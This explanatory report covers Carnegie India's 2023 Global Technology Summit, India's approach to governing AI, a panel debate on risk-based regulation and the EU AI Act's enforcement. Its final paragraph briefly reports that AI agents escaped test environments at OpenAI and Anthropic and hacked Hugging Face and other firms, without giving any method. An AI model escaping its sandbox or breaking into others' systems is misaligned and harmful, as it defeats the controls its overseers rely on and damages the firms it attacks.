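# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit 2023 on the Geopolitics of Technology

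## What was the 2023 Global Technology Summit, and who spoke at it?

The 2023 Global Technology Summit was a conference on technology and foreign policy that the think tank Carnegie India and India's Ministry of External Affairs held in New Delhi from 4 to 6 December. It was the eighth in a series that began in 2016. Its theme was "Geopolitics of Technology", and the programme in Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors, export controls, space and digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems on which governments and firms build services. The summit took place a month after the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and a week before the members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) met in New Delhi.

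### The hosts and the series

Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution based in Washington. The centre opened in 2016 and works on technology and society, political economy and security, according to NoticeBard's *Global Technology Summit 2023* (2023), an advance notice of the event. Its partner in the ministry is the Policy Planning and Research Division. ANI's *Eighth edition of Global Technology Summit to begin in New Delhi* (2023), a wire report on the ministry's press release, described the summit as India's "flagship event on geo-technology".

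The ministry's part in the series grew over time, and the focus moved from India's digital economy to relations between states. According to Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016), the ministry "supported" the first summit, which was held in Bengaluru on 6 and 7 December 2016 and covered the digital economy. Bengaluru, the centre of the Indian software industry, was also the venue in 2017, 2018 and 2019, when the themes were technology and diplomacy, technology and society, and data. The sixth summit, in December 2021, took place in New Delhi. By the seventh, in late 2022, the ministry was co-host and the theme was "Geopolitics of Technology", according to Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022). The organisers kept that theme for 2023.

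Carnegie India has also reworded the purpose of the series. In 2016 it wanted a framework of engagement that would address everyone's concerns without hindering "technological progress or core national interests". Its current series page, *Global Technology Summit*, replaces that phrase with "technological progress and innovation", dropping the reference to national interests. The government's presence at the summit has not shrunk, however. Three ministers from the Ministry of External Affairs spoke in 2023, and two other speakers were listed by their offices in the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. The programme lists nobody from an opposition party.

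After 2023, the organisers held a smaller dialogue in Bengaluru in October 2024 and the ninth full summit in April 2025. At the tenth, held in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026, foreign minister S. Jaishankar said that AI would reshape the global order, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

### Between Bletchley Park and GPAI

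India had made a commitment on AI safety a month before the summit. On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A UK government press release (2023) lists India among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, endorsed a declaration there. China also took part.

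*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or through developers' failure to keep them in line with human intent. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write risk-based domestic policies, with stricter rules where harm is more likely or more severe. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, which left India considerable freedom to choose its own.

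The Bletchley Park summit produced two more agreements. All the countries present, including India, welcomed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) attributes the plan for state-led testing of new models before release only to "a number of countries" and the companies that develop frontier models. India's endorsement of the declaration did not by itself make it a party to the testing.

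Fifteen founding members, including India, launched GPAI in 2020 to promote responsible AI through joint projects between governments and experts. By December 2023 it had 29 members. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership carries no legally binding obligations. GPAI focuses on applying agreed principles rather than drafting high-level norms. It does no work on national defence, which was the subject of a keynote and a panel at the Global Technology Summit.

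During the Global Technology Summit, India was GPAI's Incoming Support Chair, though accounts of the period variously call it "chair", "support chair" and "lead chair". GPAI has three chairs at once, a Lead Chair for the current year, an Incoming Support Chair and an Outgoing Support Chair, who serve staggered one-year terms. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers approved in New Delhi on 13 December, lists Japan as Lead Chair for 2023, France as Outgoing Support Chair, and India as Incoming Support Chair and Lead Chair for 2024. PMIndia (2023), the website of the Indian Prime Minister's Office, correctly used both of India's titles, incoming support chair and lead chair for 2024, in one sentence. Some of the confusion probably comes from India's role as host. The Lead Chair normally hosts the annual GPAI summit, but the members can agree otherwise, and India hosted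 the meeting of 12 to 14 December before its year as Lead Chair began.

GPAI partnered with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in July 2024. GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union as members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

### The three days

The programme has 50 items, with six on the first day, 21 on the second and 23 on the third. Eight were video messages, which leaves 42 live sessions, in line with the ministry's forecast of more than 40. India Education Diary's *Geopolitics of Technology takes centre stage* (2023) lists The Oberoi, a hotel in New Delhi, as the venue and the news channel WION as the official broadcaster.

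The first day was an evening session. Jaishankar opened it with an address in which he said that technologies need regulation because many "come with their downsides", Lokmat Times reported. He then talked with Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India. Jonathan Finer, the US Principal Deputy National Security Advisor, discussed national security and technology. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and the first chairman of the authority that runs India's identity system, gave a keynote on DPI and AI. Salima Bah, Sierra Leone's technology minister, gave a ministerial address. The evening's one panel, "What Is the Future of Artificial Intelligence?", had seven speakers and was scheduled for an hour, according to the advance timetable in NoticeBard.

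Eight of the second day's 21 items, including four of its seven panels, were about digital public infrastructure (DPI). India's two best-known examples are Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Aadhaar is a state-issued identity number linked to a resident's fingerprints and iris scans. UPI lets people send money instantly by phone between accounts at different banks. Banks can use Aadhaar to check customers' identities, and shops can use UPI to take payments, without building their own systems.

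The main reason is India's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which had ended on 30 November, four days before the summit opened. India had used the presidency to promote DPI abroad. In one panel description, the organisers credited it with having "globalized the 'DPI' terminology" and given other countries a framework they could adopt. In another, they called for the "global institutionalization" of DPI. The preparation went back a year. The first day of the 2022 summit was titled "India's Digital Way: The Road to G20" and dealt with digital identity and cross-border payments, according to the Embassy of India, Lima's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022).

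The speakers on the DPI panels were people who might adopt such systems, pay for them or build on them. Bah returned for the panel on taking DPI global, joined by an executive from Meta. Speakers on the other panels included staff of the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme, the US and German aid agencies and the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, and executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Mastercard. One session dealt more directly with regulation. It was about *The Third Way*, a book by the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who proposes that governments write regulatory principles into the code of digital systems so that private firms can innovate on top of them without fear of breaking the rules. The organisers acknowledged that DPI had "challenges" but assumed that it succeeded at scale, and no privacy or digital-rights group was represented on any of the four panels.

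On the same day, officials from the Kenyan and Brazilian data protection authorities joined a panel on privacy law in developing countries. The subject was topical in India, which had passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act that year. A panel late in the day discussed the fragmentation of world politics after war broke out in Ukraine and the Middle East.

AI dominated 6 December, appearing in the titles of eleven of the 23 items. The day began with a conversation with Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, followed by the panel "Intelligent Regulation of AI". Thea Rozman Kendler, the US official in charge of export controls, then gave a keynote and joined a panel on those controls, which are government limits on selling goods such as advanced AI chips to other countries. Another panel covered the Initiative on Critical and Emerging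 Technology (iCET), a US-Indian cooperation programme that had begun in January 2023. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke on military AI, and an Intel executive spoke on compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. The third general panel on AI, "The Evolving AI Landscape: Risks and Responsibilities", came in the second half of the programme, before sessions on skills and a closing debate on the world order.

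### Public talk, closed rooms and no communiqué

All of these sessions were public, but the summit series also includes closed-door discussions. *Global Technology Summit 2022 Action Points* (Sharma, Rai and colleagues, 2023), published by Carnegie India, presents takeaways from the 2022 summit's closed-door discussions as short commentaries. The 2024 dialogue in Bengaluru had invitation-only workshops and roundtables on DPI and approaches to AI safety (Carnegie India, *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024*, 2024). For the tenth summit, the ministry announced ten closed-door sessions and more than 25 public ones (IANS, *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2*, 2026). The 2023 programme covers only the public sessions, so it is a guide only to what governments and companies were willing to say publicly.

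The programme lists no drafting session, vote or joint statement, and the ministry's advance announcement does not mention an agreed text. At Bletchley Park and the GPAI meeting, by contrast, governments negotiated and endorsed joint texts. A minister who took a position at the Global Technology Summit did not commit anyone else to it. The programme carries Carnegie India's usual notice that the organisation takes no institutional positions on public policy.

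Three days before the summit opened, ANI reported that the ministry expected about a hundred speakers, "thousands of participants", and a group of students and young professionals from India and the rest of South Asia.

### Who spoke about AI

Three panels dealt with AI in general rather than its use in payments, weapons or the workplace. The panels had 19 seats, not counting the three moderators, who were all from Carnegie.

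| Panel | Companies | Governments and OECD | Law, universities, non-profits | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Is the Future of Artificial Intelligence? | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Intelligent Regulation of AI | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The Evolving AI Landscape | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

Eighteen people filled these 19 seats, because Eunice Huang, Google's head of AI policy for the Asia-Pacific region, sat on two panels. Business held ten of the seats if we count Matthan, a speaker on the regulation panel who is a partner in the commercial law firm Trilegal.

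Companies thus had the largest share of seats. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic) held eight of the nine company seats, and the German software firm SAP held the other. No Indian technology company was on these panels. Most of the company speakers worked in public policy or government relations. Judging by job titles, only two of the 18 people were AI scientists: Mathis Börner of SAP and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads AI research centres at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

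The opening panel had speakers from the governments of India, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. In describing the panel, the organisers asked whether governments, the private sector and civil society could steer generative AI together, but the only civil society participant was the moderator. None of the six speakers on the regulation panel was a government official, although Chandrasekhar had spoken just before it.

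The United States had eight officials on the programme, more than any other foreign government. No speaker came from a Chinese institution, even in the session on export controls, whose organisers gave the restrictions on selling AI chips to China as their leading example. Japan and France, which held the other two GPAI chairs, had no officials on the programme either. African and Latin American speakers took part in the sessions on DPI, data protection and skills, but the three general AI panels had no one representing an institution from either region, in a year when India was presenting itself as a voice for the Global South. Those panels also had no speakers from trade unions, digital-rights groups or the AI Safety Institute that the UK had launched at Bletchley Park. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, was the only speaker from a company founded chiefly to build frontier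 models.

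## How did India's ministers want AI to be governed?

India's ministers argued for encouraging the use of AI, making online platforms legally responsible for harm to their users, and agreeing within months on a framework for all countries. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, opened the summit with a speech on technology and national power. Two days later, Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, set out the government's position on AI.

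### Jaishankar on technology and power

On 4 December, Jaishankar spoke about technology in general. According to an ANI report carried by ThePrint, he argued that balances of power and the "making and unmaking of nations" reflect how technology has grown. He said India had started late. Its economic reforms began three decades earlier, but "the era of reform was not necessarily the era of technology", and the country was still catching up in many areas.

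Jaishankar's main evidence of progress was DPI, which he described, using Prime Minister Narendra Modi's phrase, as "democratising technology". He said the huge number of UPI payments showed how readily people adopt technology when it is available. The payments are good evidence of demand but weak evidence that control is widely shared, since a few institutions can run a system that hundreds of millions of people use. Jaishankar seems to have had control in mind too, since according to Prensa Latina's *India stresses the need to democratize technology* (2023), he wanted more democratic and responsible use of technology to avoid the consequences of monopoly.

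He applied a similar idea to trade in his conversation with Rudra Chaudhuri. A globalised economy "means dispersed production", he said, rather than production at the centre and consumers everywhere else. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the IT ministry, made the same point about AI on that evening's panel. ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that without a global framework, the technology "may get limited to a few companies or a few countries". Singh therefore saw international rules as a way to spread AI as well as restrain it.

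Jaishankar called for regulation of technologies with harmful uses, noting that states had met this need in the past through "regimes, treaties and rules". He deferred to Chandrasekhar on responsible AI, calling him "absolutely the right person" to speak for the government.

### Chandrasekhar's hybrid

Chandrasekhar spoke on 6 December with Evan Feigenbaum, a vice president of the Carnegie Endowment. He called AI a "kinetic enabler" of the digital economy, meaning it would speed up growth already under way. According to a government press release in Nagaland Tribune's *India does not believe in adopting a ‘one-size-fits-all model’* (2023), he expected the digital economy to make up 20 per cent of India's GDP by 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023 and 4 per cent in 2014.

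On his figures, the share had grown by seven percentage points in nine years, and meeting the target required another nine in about three, roughly four times the earlier pace. The press release gives no estimate of how much AI would contribute. In *Hon’able Minister of State Shri. Rajeev Chandrasekhar on governing AI*, Chandrasekhar (2024) repeated the target a month later and again named AI as the enabler.

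Chandrasekhar wanted guardrails for AI that people could easily understand and regulators could easily apply. But India was counting on AI for growth, so it had reason to fear rules that would slow it down. "Governments, when they react, tend to overreact," he said, according to CIOTechOutlook's *India Should Embrace AI's Potential Says IT Minister* (2023). India did not want to "demonise" AI or look at it "only through the prism of safety and trust".

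He presented India's approach as a hybrid of the American and European models. He said the American model lets the market regulate, while the European model puts citizens' rights first. He said neither worked for India, which would try to foster innovation while protecting every citizen's rights. Patel (2023) reported this as the main news of the session in *Hybrid EU-US model of AI regulation is the best approach for India*.

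The hybrid was most definite on online platforms. Chandrasekhar said that India was moving from self-regulation to holding platforms legally accountable for safety and trust, and was dealing with misinformation and deepfakes on that basis. He was blunter in Bengaluru later that month, saying "We must move away from light touch regulation" and that the "self-regulation train" had left the station long ago, according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar MoS IT cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*.

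Singh, from the same ministry, had told ThePrint at the summit that the world needed one policy that combined innovation with "light-touch regulation". His position and Chandrasekhar's are compatible if India regulates AI developers lightly and the platforms that spread AI output strictly. But some companies, such as Google and Meta, both build AI models and run platforms, and a chatbot can harm a user without a third party posting anything. The hybrid, as Chandrasekhar described it, did not settle who would be liable in such a case.

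### A global framework within months

Chandrasekhar wanted countries to agree on AI rules quickly. On 6 December he said that governments should align on "a common protocol or framework for AI" over the next six months, before the AI safety summit planned for South Korea in May 2024. On 16 December, in Bengaluru, he called for "a granular set of principles and rules that all countries can follow". In a press release carried by India Bureaucracy's *We need a global framework urgently* (2023), he said the need was urgent because within six to nine months AI would evolve in ways that people might not anticipate or fully understand.

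He argued for global rules because, he said, 80 to 90 per cent of online crime and harm crosses legal borders, and the perpetrator may be in one country, the victim in another and the crime in a third. He cited no source for the figure, but the problem is real, because even a country with excellent laws cannot enforce them against someone abroad without help from other governments.

This partly reconciles a light approach at home with an urgent one abroad. India could keep its own rules few and simple and still need other states to recognise the same offences and cooperate in pursuing them. On this reading, the global framework would be a minimum that each country could add to.

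Other parts of his position are harder to reconcile. At the summit he said there was no "one-size-fits-all model to adopt". Ten days later he wanted detailed rules for everyone, and more detailed rules would leave less room for an Indian hybrid. His timetable also fits badly with his warning about overreaction, since governments that must agree on detailed rules in six months are more likely to write bad ones.

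Another problem is that the method he proposed would do little about developments nobody had anticipated, though these were his reason for urgency. Governments would agree on some principles, list known harms and crimes, and add to the list as they encountered malicious or biased models. That could work for deepfakes, which people already knew how to recognise.

Chandrasekhar's remarks on the Bletchley Park summit varied too. At the summit, according to *India's AI Strategy* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), he said that innovation should not get ahead of regulation. In New Delhi a month later, he found it "satisfying" that safety and trust had dominated the talks, which he said matched India's position since 2021. In Bengaluru, he recalled telling the Bletchley participants that they were making a mistake and "creating a narrative that is demonising AI". He could consistently welcome a discussion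 of safety and find it excessive, but he did not say how much attention to safety would be too much, so other governments had little to go on in negotiating a text.

### The case for putting use first

In his keynote on the first evening, Nandan Nilekani made the fullest case for India's emphasis on using AI. He began with what DPI had achieved. Aadhaar had given an identity to more than 1.3 billion people, and electronic identity checks had made it easier to open bank accounts in large numbers. UPI had grown from nothing to 11 billion transactions a month, serving 350 million individuals and 50 million merchants, according to IT Voice's *Nandan Nilekani clarifies the significance of prioritizing data over models in AI*. The records of those transactions helped people get credit.

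AI would take this further by removing barriers of language and complexity. Nilekani proposed renaming DPI "digital public intelligence". His examples, listed in The Sociable's *‘Digital public infrastructure is re-christened as digital public intelligence’* (2023), were modest and practical: the translation of 20,963 judgments into regional languages for the Supreme Court, payments by voice, and a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about a state benefit. Nilekani and Bhojwani (2023) point out in *Unlocking India’s Potential with AI* that even a simple welfare form can be daunting for someone who cannot read.

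Nilekani also said India was short of text and recorded speech in its own languages, and of local data, and should collect these in a form that any model could use. It could then take open-source models, which their developers release for others to adapt, and train them further on Indian data for particular tasks. He predicted that models would become a commodity within three years and said India should stay out of the "model rat race". Someone raised the risk that developers would restrict the use of open models. Nilekani bet that competition would push developers towards fewer restrictions, because users would choose the less restrictive model.

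The strongest argument for India's position is that if AI can help a farmer claim a benefit or a litigant read a judgment, rules that delay it also do harm, much of it to poor people. India had already shown that it could deliver digital services cheaply to a very large population. Rules written mainly for the risks of the most advanced models could burden small, specialised systems that pose few of those risks.

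The record of DPI supports only part of this. Success with payments shows that India can reach people at scale, but not that AI advice will be reliable. A payment either arrives or fails, and a fingerprint either matches a record or does not, but a chatbot can give a farmer a fluent answer that is wrong, and the farmer may have no way to tell. According to CIOTechOutlook, Nivruti Rai, the head of the government's investment agency, Invest India, told the summit that people recognised the drawbacks of not using AI, but that defects, bias, manipulation and malware made a legal framework necessary. She also recommended technical safeguards such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

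The government did not fully share Nilekani's view of models either. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* cites an Indian newspaper report of 1 December 2023 in which Chandrasekhar said "we must have our own sovereign AI". He did not think it was enough for India to have an AI ecosystem that depended on Google, Meta and Indian companies. At the summit he admitted India had limited capacity to train large models, and in Bengaluru he said the government would spend money to build them. Nilekani's plan was cheaper, but it left India dependent on foreign companies' willingness to keep releasing good models.

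### Doubts from Carnegie India

Sharma, who helped convene the summit, and Ramann raised some of the doubts in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (2023), published a week before the event in a series on its theme. They agreed that India should develop its own approach and could offer it to other countries in the Global South. But they noted that India had "yet to take a stance on AI governance" and had less AI infrastructure than the jurisdictions already setting norms.

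Sharma and Ramann therefore recommended a different order of work from Chandrasekhar's. They wrote that India "must clearly define its approach" before it took part in creating common frameworks. This is sensible advice for a negotiator, because a government that has not chosen its own rules cannot easily tell which shared ones to accept. The drawback, which they also observed, is that others continue to write the norms while India decides.

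They also described three approaches to governing AI, whereas Chandrasekhar named two. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan relied on self-regulation and guiding principles, while the European Union, Canada and Brazil leaned towards formal legislation. China wrote precise rules for particular AI technologies. India hoped to build agreement through GPAI, but only four of its 29 members were from the Global South, so a consensus there would have been a weak basis for speaking on the developing world's behalf.

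Mohanty and Sahu published their essay in February 2024 as one of Carnegie India's takeaways from the summit. They were sympathetic to a strategy built on innovation and welfare, and expected light regulation to appeal to countries that did not share the rich world's "obsession with 'existential risk'". They cited no government that had said so. But they wrote that India's domestic regulation "remains lacking" and that the government had no coherent strategy. It had responded to deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats, often after incidents involving public figures, and the problem persisted.

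They wanted the government to provide details that Chandrasekhar's hybrid approach lacked. They asked for an explanation of how the government's 2021 responsible AI principles applied in practice, a classification of AI risks, clearer categories for the different companies that build and supply AI systems, and rules on liability, including when a company would be protected from it.

India's new data protection law illustrates a trade-off that the word "hybrid" can hide. The law excludes publicly available personal data, which, as Mohanty and Sahu note in their essay, may allow developers to train models on it. That helps Indian developers who are short of data, but it gives people less protection for information about them that is already public. On this point the law favours innovation over the citizen's rights that Chandrasekhar promised to safeguard.

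### From GPAI to the tenth summit

India's first chance to win support for its position was the GPAI meeting, a week after the summit. Singh had told ThePrint that he hoped the meeting would produce a declaration on access to computing power and data, unbiased algorithms and ways of assessing AI systems. The declaration that ministers approved on 13 December went furthest on access. According to Mohanty and Sahu, members agreed to promote equitable access to AI resources for the developing world under the heading of "collaborative AI".

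Chandrasekhar welcomed GPAI's declaration that AI should be inclusive and not the possession of a few countries, calling it "crucial". But the meeting did not produce the detailed common rules he wanted, and he was still calling for them three days after the ministers had approved their text. No such rules emerged in the six to nine months he had allowed, and none exist today.

India took the light approach at home. In November 2025 the IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which rely on existing laws rather than a new AI statute and include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. They also recommend a risk assessment framework suited to India and a graded system of liability, two of the gaps Mohanty and Sahu had identified.

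In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park. The first had "safety" in its title, and the change to "impact" suited India's preference for talking about how AI is used. Pramod Varma, the former chief architect of Aadhaar, who had spoken on digital public infrastructure at the 2023 summit, gave a keynote. He said India was well placed to spread AI because a decade of digital investment had brought a billion people into the formal system, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026). Nilekani had made a similar argument in 2023. The moderator of another session described India's stance as pragmatic and said it would adopt several global models and not dwell on artificial general intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)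 India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Carnegie India formally took part in the preparations in December 2025, when its dialogue in New Delhi was an official pre-summit event, according to New Kerala's *India's AI Advantage* (2025). There Chaudhuri described India's approach as one of adoption and public benefit rather than "fear-driven regulation", in the words of The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). His description resembles what Chandrasekhar said in 2023, but that is not evidence that the 2023 summit shaped the guidelines or the AI Impact Summit.

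Nilekani gave the same advice in 2026. He said India could become the world's "AI use-case capital" by focusing on practical applications and leaving the race for chips and large models to others, according to Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026).

India's statements about common rules have changed the most. In September 2026 Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." According to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he meant that countries should decide for themselves which AI models to develop and how to use them. Chandrasekhar had leaned this way in 2023 when he said he wanted sovereign AI, but he had also called for one set of rules. The new emphasis also fits poorly with Nilekani's forecast that models would become a commodity by this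 month. If they had, the right to develop one's own would matter much less.

In October 2026 Jaishankar was still calling for regulation, guardrails and more inclusive development of AI, according to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026). Open Magazine's *Jaishankar’s ‘Goldilocks’ Pitch* (2026) summarises him as arguing that month that AI was too consequential to leave to the market. This is a firmer line on markets than Chandrasekhar's hybrid, although the two men held different offices and spoke to different audiences. The foreign minister now makes these arguments himself, having left the subject to a colleague in 2023.

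At the tenth summit, on 3 December 2026, Jaishankar spoke again about technology and power, and he was less confident that states could control either. He said the world was heading for an "unstable equilibrium" in which technology spreads too quickly and unevenly for any country to shape the international order as tightly as before. Governments and a few institutions had controlled nuclear and space technology, he said in Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), but today's technologies are commercial and widely available, and open-source development spreads them faster. He gave the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, as an example of a weaker force that uses AI to make up for limited resources. In 2023, Chandrasekhar had talked mostly about deepfakes, misinformation and online crime.

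Jaishankar wanted India to build its own capabilities, reliable supply chains and trusted partnerships. He pointed to the Quad, a grouping of India, the United States, Japan and Australia, where technology has become central to the agenda, according to a Hindi report by Kumar (2026), *India should leverage its diversity and talent in the global tech race*. In 2023 he had cited treaties as the way the world deals with dangerous technologies. His account of how AI spreads suggests why treaties would be harder to use for AI than for nuclear weapons, where they have to bind only a small number of governments. An AI treaty would also have to reach companies, open-source developers and armed groups, which don't sign treaties.

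## What did companies and scholars say about regulating AI?

The companies wanted governments to agree on broad principles and warned that conflicting national rules would keep AI products out of some markets. They accepted some regulation, and Anthropic expected legal requirements for the most powerful models. The sharpest disagreement was over whether anyone can estimate the risk of a frontier model well enough to base rules on it.

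Most of this argument took place on 6 December in the panel "Intelligent Regulation of AI", which Amlan Mohanty of Carnegie India moderated. MediaNama, an Indian technology policy news site, published the fullest account, which quotes every panellist except Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe.

### Regulatory fragmentation

Michael Sellitto of Anthropic was worried that if countries regulate AI very differently, developers may be unable to offer their models to people and businesses in some of them. He said this could affect trade and security. Marcus Bartley Johns of Microsoft said fragmented regulation would slow the spread of AI and make it harder to take "great ideas from countries like India" elsewhere. He thought it would also hurt small firms, which struggle to raise money if they cannot tell investors what the rules will be in a year or two.

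Johns's point about small firms combines two problems. The first is that investors want rules that last, which a country can provide whatever its neighbours do. The second is that laws differ between countries. A firm that sells in ten countries must study ten laws, and a start-up has far fewer sales than Microsoft over which to spread the expense. Stable national laws would reassure investors but would not reduce these legal costs.

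Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all offer the same models in many countries, so uniform rules would save them money whether or not the rules protected the public. In MediaNama's account, the company speakers did not mention that governments can learn from one another's mistakes when their rules differ.

Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy policy, said that no single set of rules would suit every country. Chandrasekhar had made the same point that morning in defence of his hybrid approach. Claybaugh said governments should look for gaps in their existing laws on privacy, copyright and bias, and adapt those laws to AI.

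Markham Cho Erickson of Google took a position between hers and Sellitto's. CNAS's *Markham Cho Erickson* describes him as a vice president leading Google's global team of policy specialists. He said that AI crosses borders, so safety rules in one jurisdiction affect people in another, and that governments should "get a basic agreement" on high-level principles. It is unclear in which session he said this, because MediaNama does not name it and Carnegie India's programme does not list him. Google's listed speaker on the other two general AI panels was Eunice Huang. Erickson may have joined a session late or spoken at an unlisted one.

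The summit's opening panel, "What Is the Future of Artificial Intelligence?", had discussed the same problem two days earlier. According to the agenda in NoticeBard, the organisers expected the technology behind generative AI to be the same everywhere while the rules varied, and asked how countries could reconcile those rules. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry answered that countries already agreed on much. He said the G20 declaration, the Bletchley Declaration, American guidelines and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had agreed principles for AI developers, had "certain common elements" that governments should bring together. He also thought governments needed to work together to make large technology companies follow an agreed framework. ThePrint's report on the panel covers only Singh, one of seven speakers.

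Singh was right that the texts overlap, but they overlap partly because they are general. Governments can all endorse safe and trustworthy AI without agreeing on the test a model must pass before release, and differences in specific requirements like this are what cost companies money.

Sellitto's warning had some basis. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. In 2024, Meta postponed the launch of its AI assistant in the European Union after Ireland's regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. The assistant launched there only in March 2025. Meta also declined to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to companies based in the EU.

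But uniform rules might not have kept these products available. Italy and Ireland were applying a data protection law that all EU members share, and a strict common rule can keep a product out of all 27 countries at once. No regulator had banned Llama 3.2. Meta chose to withhold it and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

Google has since spoken more warmly of national differences. In 2023 its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that global alignment on AI was going "surprisingly well" (The Hill, *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*, 2023). By June 2025 Wilson White, its policy head for the Asia-Pacific region, was calling India's approach a model for AI lawmaking because the government saw the dangers of regulating too much too early (Rediff, *India's AI regulation can be a model*, 2025). In February 2026 Sachin Kakkar,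 a Google engineering director in India, argued against "copy-pasting" foreign regulations (Business Today, *India's AI future can't be built on copy-paste regulation*, 2026). A company can want both shared principles and local rules without contradicting itself, especially if it expects the local rules to be light.

### Can anyone calculate the risk of a frontier model?

Sellitto said that Anthropic releases its models where the risks are low, but first tests them and makes them safer where the risks may be higher. He wanted this risk-based approach to start as self-regulation, and wanted governments to eventually turn it into legal requirements for more powerful systems.

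The practical case for that order is that in 2023 nobody had settled how to test for dangerous capabilities, and a law written too early might have fixed a poor test in place. But in the meantime, companies would choose both the tests and the pass marks. MediaNama did not report a date or event at which Sellitto thought the law should take over.

Johanna Weaver, the founding director of the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University, called risk-based regulation "fundamentally flawed" for advanced frontier models. She said that risk is a calculation of probability, and that these models operate in ways that are "impossible to predict".

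Her objection is strong against any rule that needs a known probability of harm. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require a $5 million safety test for a model that might cause $100 billion of damage, and the test would reliably catch the danger. If the chance of the damage is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 million, far more than the test costs. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $100,000, far less than the test costs. A regulator who cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth cannot decide by comparing the test's cost with the expected loss.

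Many graded rules do not need that figure. A law can require tests for any model that could plausibly cause very severe harm, however unlikely the harm seems. It can also apply once a model passes a measurable threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a capability found in tests.

Training compute is easy to measure, and before training starts, developers know roughly how much they will use. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better methods let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. Capability tests measure danger more directly, since they can check whether a model is able to break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Testers may still miss an ability, and a model may behave differently in use. Weaver's point is therefore a good reason for wide safety margins and monitoring after release, but not a reason to reject every rule that gets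 stricter as danger increases.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that can be applied without estimating a probability. According to the European Commission, providers of these models must notify it and then assess and mitigate the risks. Companies then face Weaver's difficulty, because they must judge which dangers are likely enough or serious enough to need action.

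Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). During that year, most of the relevant providers signed a code of practice, and the Commission's AI Office held technical talks with them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

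In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this did not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. A staff shortage may affect that enforcement more. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

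The powers now face their first test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and three other firms. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations this month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

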